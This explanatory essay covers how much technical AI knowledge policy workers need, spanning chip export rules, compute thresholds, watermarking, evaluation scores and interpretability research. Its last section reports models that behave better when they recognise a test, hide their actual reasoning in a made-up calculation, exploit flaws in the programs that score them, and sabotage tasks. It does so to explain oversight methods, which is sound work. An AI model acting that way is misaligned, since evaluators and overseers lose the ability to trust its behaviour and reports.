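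People can also build a reputation without a programme. 80,000 Hours recommends writing publicly about policy questions, in addition to the industry jobs mentioned earlier. It also says that 20 to 30 informal conversations is normal for someone trying to break into a new part of Washington. For a lawyer, publishing a careful analysis of what a model evaluation would prove in court might be especially useful, because readers could judge the lawyer's understanding of both the law and AI.

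### A study plan for a law graduate

Before ChatGPT existed, a German law student who wanted to work on AI governance found that she couldn't fully follow the papers. She didn't really know what "neural network" meant, and even a summation sign confused her. She paused her degree and studied almost full-time for about three months, while working part-time as a research assistant at the Legal Priorities Project, a research group.

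She decided against a textbook of more than a thousand pages, and against a semester of computer science because the first courses were mostly basic mathematics and hardware. She began with two overviews, one of them a US Defense Department guide for non-technical military personnel. Then she spent roughly a month each on Python programming, statistics and Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course. She skipped the recommended mathematics and had to stop only once to learn some of it, in the second week of Ng's course, when she needed calculus with vectors and matrices.

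Afterwards she could follow papers that mentioned supervised learning or overfitting (when a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones). The statistics also made her own research more solid. But she suspected that a non-technical person could get most of the knowledge relevant to governance from the overviews and from governance papers, and she was unsure how much the rest had added.

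That doubt makes sense if the goal is conceptual understanding. Someone who wants research literacy needs more, though perhaps not in the same proportions. The plan below starts with an overview, as hers does, but cuts the programming and adds a final stage of reading papers and evaluation reports critically. The hours are rough estimates.

| Stage | Hours | Materials | Test before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
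| Concepts | 20 | *Machine Learning for Humans*, a series of blog posts she recommends; the parts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on how developers build models | Explain pretraining, fine-tuning and inference to another lawyer |
| Statistics | 60 | Two introductory online courses covering probability, sampling error and regression | Judge whether a gap between two scores could be chance |
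| Programming | 30 | *Automate the Boring Stuff with Python*, up to chapter 6 | Calculate an average score from a list of test results |
| Machine learning | 50 | Ng's course or a similar one, plus an introduction to transformers | Explain why a model's score on questions it saw in training is misleading |
| Critical reading | 60 | Twelve papers and evaluation reports, at five hours each | Write a page on what each one shows, and have an engineer check it |

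The total is 220 hours, or 22 weeks at ten hours a week. If the law student worked 30 hours a week for 13 weeks, she spent about 390 hours.

Statistics gets as much time as critical reading because so many claims about models are comparisons of scores. Suppose model A answers 124 of 200 questions correctly (62%) and model B answers 132 (66%). If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far it would typically vary by chance, is

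√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.048

The gap is 4 percentage points and the standard error is 4.8, so chance could easily explain it. A developer who announced that B was better would be overclaiming. If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would usually give a more precise result, and a good reader would check the report for it.

DeepSeek-AI's report on V4 and CAISI's evaluation of the same model, which give the conflicting estimates mentioned earlier, are a good pair to start with for the last stage.

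### The dispute over funded fellows

Horizon, rather than the host office, pays its fellows, and critics object to where the money comes from. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, traced much of it to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and focuses heavily on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2022, it set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first cohort. By the time of the article, Horizon fellows were working for the three senators who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI.

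Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licensing advanced AI, which Blumenthal had proposed, would entrench the few companies able to comply. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to companies the new laws would affect. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

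Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and gave it no stake in the company. The spokesperson also said that rules aimed at frontier models would burden the biggest companies most. Both pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

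The best evidence that the programme favoured a particular outlook is a document Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. In it, the funder said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Horizon's website no longer had that language in 2023. Even without screening, a fellowship that people mostly hear about through effective altruist networks would attract many applicants who share those concerns.

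Politico had less evidence that fellows changed policy. Several offices said that senior staff supervised the fellows. The Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Fortune (2023) overstated the story when it described an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington", because Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Horizon was less open about its funding, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of it still came from Open Philanthropy.

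More recent criticism has come from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so the programme does not obviously favour one party. The article focused on export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, for example, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for such chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow was involved. The newspaper also reported that Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions and said that both its fellows and its donors span the ideological spectrum. Some fellows have published essays against the movement's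 more apocalyptic arguments.

By autumn 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that a White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families". Whatever their own views, applicants who hope to work in the executive branch now have to consider how a fellowship with these funders will look to the people hiring.

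Zwetsloot said he hoped government offices would eventually have enough permanent experts to make fellowships like his unnecessary. Moore started TechCongress because he had struggled with technology questions as a congressional staffer and could find few experts to ask. While that shortage lasts, an office where only the fellow understands the models will find it hard to separate the fellow's technical knowledge from their policy opinions.

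## Which policy outcomes turned on technical detail, and which on something else?

A government office where nobody understands AI will make some mistakes because of that and others that no engineer could have prevented. US chip export controls provide examples of both, and the government has had to explain each revision in public.

### Chip exports

In October 2022, the US government began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only for chips that reached two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that could do 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers reached this limit. The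 second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

The transfer rate was sensible to look at because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. If the links between these expensive chips are slow, they sit idle.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, reached both limits. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a processing performance of 4,992, and it transfers 600 gigabytes per second. By November, Nvidia had an alternative for Chinese customers, the A800. Its transfer rate was 400 gigabytes per second, according to The Express Tribune, but it did arithmetic as fast as the A100. In a statement carried by Euronews (2022), Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia altered its newer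 H100 for China too. It had good reason to read the rule closely, because the controls had threatened to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue (Fortune, 2023).

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test. The bureau had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. The new test left out the transfer rate, so any chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more, including the A800, needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data.

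The bureau also added a limit on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from combining larger numbers of smaller chips. A chip with a processing performance as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Suppose Nvidia had divided the A100, which measures about 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips. Each would have a processing performance of 1,664, far below 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would be about 6.0. An official called this a "chiplet workaround" in Export Compliance Daily.

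The new rule also had a lower tier, for which exporters to China could notify the bureau in advance instead of applying for a licence. For chips of moderate density, this tier began at a processing performance of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing performance of 2,368. A chip generating text often spends more time fetching a model's weights from memory than doing arithmetic, so the H20's very fast memory made it better at running models than its processing performance suggested.

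| Rule | Test | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence at processing performance of 4,800 and transfer rate of 600 GB/s | A100 needs a licence; A800 does not |
| October 2023 | Licence at processing performance of 4,800, or 1,600 with density of 5.92; lower tier below that | A800 needs a licence; H20 falls just outside both tiers |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for China if processing performance is under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s | H200 becomes eligible for a licence |

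Someone with no knowledge of AI can see that a chip could escape the 2022 test by falling below one of the two limits. Judging whether an A800 would still train a large model well takes research literacy (level 2), enough to read a paper on how developers spread training over many chips and see how much time the chips spend communicating. It also takes knowledge of hardware, which the four-level scale doesn't measure.

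80,000 Hours uses the altered chip to argue that governments need more people with technical skills, but the Bureau of Industry and Security may have known about the gap in its 2022 rule and accepted it. The bureau had consulted its technical advisory committees before publishing the rule. It said it acted quickly because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment, and that it did not want to interfere unduly with trade. The rule's instructions for calculating operations per second contained a clearer technical mistake. Commenters pointed out that the calculation could be done in several ways, and the bureau agreed that its instructions did not ensure consistent answers and rewrote them.

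### Compute thresholds

Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute have a similar problem. Legislators care about what a model can do, but they cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, using the rule of thumb from earlier:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Backpropagation takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

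Meta's Llama 3.1 models include one with about 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and another with about 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion.

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and report serious incidents. Only the larger model exceeds this threshold, but the smaller one would too if it were trained on 24 trillion tokens. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, which neither model reaches.

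The formula is easy to misapply. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, instead of only the active ones, gives 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would wrongly put its pretraining above both thresholds. The earlier estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below both.

Even when people apply it correctly, the formula is a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it was when legislators chose these thresholds. One reason is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes much of its own training material. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. V4-Pro's pretraining fell short of the EU threshold by about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At eight operations per active parameter, the model would cross the threshold after training on about 760 billion tokens it had generated, or fewer if the developer also had it generate answers that were then discarded.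 Reinforcement learning can also improve mathematics and coding a lot for the compute it uses, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in ability.

Another problem is that a threshold on training compute leaves out inference compute. Lawmakers also have to decide whether a company that cheaply fine-tunes someone else's model is a developer too.

The EU counts any computing done before release to make a model more capable. The Act gives pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning as examples, so reinforcement learning should count too. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than a company needs to remove a model's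 safeguards. California's law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law counts the compute customers use to run the finished model.

Both laws have ways to deal with an outdated threshold. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it, taking into account the model's benchmark results and number of users. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes.

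Someone with conceptual understanding (level 1) would know to ask which stages of training a threshold includes. Avoiding the mistakes described here takes level 2, because the drafter has to follow the calculation and understand why its result no longer tracks ability so closely. The EU's drafters could not have foreseen all of this, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, after the EU had adopted its Act. But they could include a way to change the measure, since they could expect it to become outdated.

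### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern. In one common method, the software uses the previous token to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but a program that can reproduce the split can count the green tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7, so a count of 140 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

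The evidence weakens quickly if someone edits the text. If a student asks another model to paraphrase those 200 tokens and the green count falls to 112, the result is only 1.7 standard deviations above average, which is not enough to accuse anyone. The evidence is also weak for short texts. A 20-token message with the original's 70% share of green tokens would be only 1.8 standard deviations above average.

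Jamie B, who has never tried to watermark anything himself, thinks policymakers can learn enough about watermarking from a few papers. He wants them to know that there are no tried and tested methods they can rely on. In his experience, non-technical people go wrong when they call for watermarking without knowing the methods or how reliable they are.

His argument is convincing for people who write legislation. Their most tempting mistake is to require a reliable label on all AI-generated text, and someone at level 2 would know to avoid it. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way only as far as technically feasible. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text.

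The people who write the technical standards behind these laws need to know more, because they have to decide how much paraphrasing a watermark should survive and how many false accusations are acceptable. At least one of them should have experience trying to remove watermarks, which takes hands-on skill (level 3).

### Open weights

*Techies Wanted* describes an influential policymaker who only recently learned that fine-tuning a model takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train it. This apparently persuaded the policymaker to support restrictions on open-sourcing certain models. The story is second-hand and the essay doesn't name the policymaker, so it is weak evidence that this change of mind happened.

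The technical point is correct, however. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/150,000 of the compute used to pretrain it. That is why a model's safeguards may not last long once its weights are public. Level 1 is enough to understand this, and a colleague could explain it in five minutes.

Knowing that fine-tuning is cheap doesn't settle what the law should be. Cheap fine-tuning also lets a hospital adapt a model to its own records without sending them to an AI company, so another policymaker could learn the same fact and become keener on open weights. The person in the anecdote either already worried about misuse or started to worry after seeing how easy it was.

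According to the essay, other influential policymakers have misunderstood what "open sourcing" means or did not realise that many AI companies aim to build agents. These are also level 1 mistakes. They may be the most common kind in legislatures, but they are also the kind a visiting engineer is most likely to notice.

### Test scores

In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by giving a model tasks of many lengths, fitting a curve to its successes and failures, and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

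The three figures describe the same model, so the differences come from how METR measured it. Scoring choices can make a very large difference. For example, models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters so much for a strong model. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours, the model succeeds on a share p of them, and the natural logarithm of its odds of success falls by 0.6 whenever the length of the task doubles. Its time horizon in hours is then

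16 × 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.6)

The horizon is about 13 hours if p is 45%, 57 hours if a different scoring rule raises p to 75%, and about 200 hours if p is 90%. The last two figures are longer than any task in the test, so they depend on the curve keeping its shape where there is no data. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

If a bill required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of more than 40 hours, about one working week, it would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under two of METR's figures and exempt it under the third. The bill's drafter would need to specify how to score the runs and to know that the test cannot reliably measure a 40-hour horizon. The drafter should also understand that 11.3 hours describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work unsupervised. The model may finish those tasks much faster or fail half of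 them.

On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on at any moment.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other companies' models, because it tests them all with the same harness. A regulator who wants to know what Astra can do when its developer sets it up well should look at 99.9%, since treating 62.7% as the limit would underestimate its abilities. But comparing 99.9% with a competitor's score on the standard harness would exaggerate Astra's lead.

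Level 2 is enough to avoid all these mistakes, since the necessary information is in the evaluators' reports. Someone at level 1 could avoid many of them by asking how the evaluator ran the test before quoting the result. Hands-on skill is needed when the report leaves something out and somebody has to rerun the test.

### Laws that assume missing methods

Laws sometimes require things that nobody knows how to do. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared the EU's AI Act, two US documents (including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI) and two sets of Chinese regulations with the technical methods that existed at the time. They found gaps in how governments dealt with data, compute, models and outputs, and called for more technical research and more technical staff in government.

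| Demand | Gap in 2024 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report large training runs (EU, US) | No way to verify that someone is training a large model | EU guidelines explain what to count; checking still depends heavily on disclosure |
| Developers must test models for serious risks (EU, US) | No tests for many risks; doubts about existing tests | More tests and independent testers; some tests are now too easy |
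| Agencies should support ways to label and detect AI content (US) | Unmarked AI content is hard to detect | Watermarks are in wider use; unmarked text is still a problem |
| Developers must report how they protect model weights (US) | Leaks are hard to prevent; ways to trace or disable leaked models are not ready | The US requirement has ended |
| Training data must have suitable statistical properties, with attention to bias (EU) | No agreed definition of fairness | Still no agreed definition |

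Testing has probably improved most. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues described the supply of independent organisations able to evaluate models as underdeveloped. Since then, METR and government bodies such as CAISI have evaluated leading models. But METR's trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol shows that tests can quickly become outdated.

In October 2024, Google DeepMind published a text-watermarking method that it had tried on about 20 million chatbot responses. The trial showed that a company can watermark text on a large scale without users noticing worse answers. The method doesn't help with text from a model whose owner chooses not to add a watermark.

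Two of the gaps need a different explanation. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so developers no longer have to report training runs or security measures under it, though the technical problem remains unsolved. The disagreement about fairness is partly about values, because researchers can show that two definitions of fairness conflict but not which one a bank should use when it decides who gets a loan.

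Reuel and colleagues also describe how engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of Boeing 737 flight-control software that investigators later linked to fatal crashes. The agency wrongly classified the software as low-risk and so did not scrutinize it more closely. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed.

These regulators were already engineers. They needed to know how one particular system could fail, and a general engineering course would not have helped them with that. An AI regulator with years of machine-learning practice could be in the same position if a developer withholds information about its model. The regulator might also one day want evidence from the model's internal workings.

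Reuel, Bucknall and others followed the paper with *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which sorts unsolved problems by what a regulator needs to do, such as assessing a model, verifying a claim about it or keeping it secure. A policy team can use it to check whether anyone knows how to do something before requiring it. This takes level 2, or a colleague who has it.

### Decisions that technical knowledge would not have changed

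The January 2026 chip rule sets detailed technical limits, but the main decision came before them. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25% fee, as JD Supra reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then set limits that both chips meet. An H200 has a processing performance of about 16,000, more than three times the 2023 licensing threshold.

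The administration had changed its view of what the US gains and loses by selling chips like the H200. Officials had not discovered that the chip was bad at training models. Technical staff were still useful for writing the conditions of sale. For example, an independent US laboratory must test each shipment, and an exporter's total shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the US. But even with a perfect understanding of the H200, the president would still have had to judge whether the sales were worth the risk.

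Officials understood the problem of remote access to chips long before they fixed it. Controls on physical exports did not stop companies from renting restricted chips over the internet. In October 2023, the bureau noted that Chinese companies were using these chips in data centres outside China, and asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules. The government issued a broader chip rule in January 2025 but never enforced it. A year later, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the remote-access loophole, according to 80,000 Hours.

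The bureau finally issued a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance in total. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). According to its text, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department.

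The rule came during a public dispute between the Treasury and Commerce departments. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of being late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed those restrictions to protect relations with China. Technical knowledge helped officials choose the limit of 12 million, but a lack of it doesn't explain why the rule took three years.

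The clearest case of politics deciding the outcome is the Senate's vote on state AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI regulations for ten years. Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money, partly because Senate rules limit what a budget bill can contain. On 1 July, they voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

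Opponents argued that states should be able to protect children and artists until Congress passed a national law. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a weaker version, then withdrew her support and led the effort to remove the ban. Her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Knowledge of Nashville's music industry would have helped a staffer predict her decision more than knowledge of how transformers work.

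## What does knowing a model's internal workings add?

Researchers pursuing level 4, mechanistic understanding, call their field mechanistic interpretability. One of its best-known results concerns a simple question about Texas.

### One answer, step by step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where the researchers worked. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence during training. Both would produce the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone which happened.

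The researchers first needed parts they could describe. Individual neurons are a poor choice because each tends to have many unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a replacement model, to imitate some of the first model's layers using 30 million "features", of which only about 235 are active at any one token. Researchers can label a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the texts that activate it.

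They then built an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of later ones on this prompt. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, "capital" features activated "say a capital" features, and the "Texas" and "say a capital" features together pushed the model towards "Austin". The graph also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

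The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed activity inside Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave answers that weren't capitals. They also ran the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

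The last experiment is the most convincing. If the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, swapping one state for another in its internal representations should not have produced the new state's capital.

### How much the explanation covers

All this work explains one answer to one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

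Their companion paper on the method, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), gives more precise measurements. The replacement for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement reconstructed the layers it imitated with an error of 21.7%. To make a graph readable, the researchers usually remove about nine-tenths of its parts, which cuts the behaviour it explains by about a fifth.

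These percentages don't measure how much of the model anyone understands. A replacement model can predict the right token through different steps than the original, which is why the experiments on Claude itself matter. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there.

### How far anyone understands current models

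*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) concluded that developers almost never understand the mechanisms of the models they build. More than twenty researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits wrote this review of the field.

One obstacle is that nobody knows whether the features researchers find are the ones the model uses. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. A team at Google DeepMind compared it with a much simpler tool, a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples to detect one particular thing from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity.

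Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used linear probes and sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 examples, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They then tested the detectors on new data with different jailbreaks, where the linear probes were nearly perfect. A detector that used one sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about twenty features could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on the new data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

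Sparse autoencoders still helped the team notice that harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, which a detector could have used to tell them apart. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simpler methods could do similar debugging, and that adding sparse autoencoders to those methods did not consistently improve detection.

Detecting something inside a model is much easier than explaining it. The probes' success matters for governance because a company could use a probe to flag dangerous requests without knowing how the model represents harmful intent.

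More recent work has not removed the doubts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features sparse autoencoders should find. The autoencoders recovered 9% of them. The figure for a real language model could be higher or lower, and researchers can't measure it because they have no list of the model's true features.

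*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the "Jacobian lens", a tool that turns a model's internal activity at a given point into a short list of words. It relies on calculating how each part of that activity changes, on average, the words the model is likely to produce now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the answer.

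The researchers could also change the model's internal representations. While the model processed a Spanish passage, they replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello". But when it simply continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The model used the representation to answer questions about the language, but didn't need it to write in Spanish.

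The lens therefore misses a lot, and Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues report in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the representations the lens reads account for less than 10% of the variation in activity in any layer. Anthropic found that a model prevented from using these representations could still converse normally, though it lost its more complex reasoning.

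Anthropic produced much of this evidence by studying its own models, but others can check the methods. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the lens findings on a model with public weights. Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools.

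An employer can't reasonably require full mechanistic understanding, because no applicant has it, not even the people who invented interpretability methods. Requiring experience in interpretability research makes sense for someone who will run such experiments, but not for someone who will draft export rules.

### When a model recognises a test

The best argument for looking inside models is that tests of their behaviour can be misleading. A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of ordinary tasks. In a test, it recognises a share q of the tasks as artificial and behaves perfectly in all of those. The tester will then observe a rate of

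(1 − q) × b

If b is 1 in 1,000 and q is 80%, the observed rate is 1 in 5,000. On average, 10,000 test runs would produce two incidents instead of ten. Running a million tests would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

Evaluators already face this problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), its published report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests of an early version by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo found that the model's outputs very often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether its aims match its developers' intentions) without substantial further experiments.

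Evaluators can read the model's chain of thought for such remarks, but what a model writes doesn't always show how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but internally it had divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and presented that as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to match.

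A model's internal workings can sometimes reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. During some alignment tests, Gurnee and colleagues found the words "fake" and "fictional" in the lens even though the model hadn't written them. When they removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved badly in ways it hadn't before. Anthropic had used a similar method in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), where suppressing internal signs that the model recognised a test made some kinds of misbehaviour more common.

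Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training. They found a feature for those flaws that was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only one when the same 100 questions were given without the chat format. In one case, suppressing this and related features cut the probability of a telltale behaviour from about 48% to 12%. The researchers who built the model had also asked four teams to discover its hidden aim. Three succeeded, using interpretability, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. Access to the model and its training data therefore mattered at least as much as any one technique.

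In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it was unacceptable to be ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work. He wanted interpretability to become something like an MRI scan for models. He said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but worried that extremely capable AI might arrive first. Amodei has a commercial interest in interpretability, which he hoped would give Anthropic's products an advantage. His goal was far beyond what interpretability methods could do at the time. A month earlier, Lindsey and colleagues had warned that their own method was very likely to miss important safety-relevant computation.

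### Reading the evidence

Most people who work in governance will see evidence about a model's internals in documents others have written. Suppose a system card reports that a model sabotaged its task in 4 of 200 test runs, and in 12 of 200 after researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. The difference is about two standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance.

A reader with research literacy (level 2) would then ask whether suppressing something unrelated has the same effect. If suppressing random features also led to sabotage in 10 of 200 runs, the most likely explanation is that any interference makes this model behave worse. The reader should also ask who chose the tests and what happened on the ones the report leaves out. Someone who has never traced a circuit could ask these questions, because they are about experimental design.

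Level 4 is necessary when the dispute is about what a feature represents. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in Texas, so even a reasonable label can be a simplification. If a company labels a feature "deception" and the feature is actually active for all fiction, the company's conclusions about deception may be wrong. Someone with the relevant skills and access to the model's internal activity has to check such labels. If the model's weights are secret, the developer has to cooperate.

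Experience with these methods also helps in judging a negative result. This could be important for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might want to include the fact that interpretability researchers looked for dangerous aims and found none. Suppose that, before the search, a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has such an aim. If the method would find it 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the chance after a clean result is

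(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%

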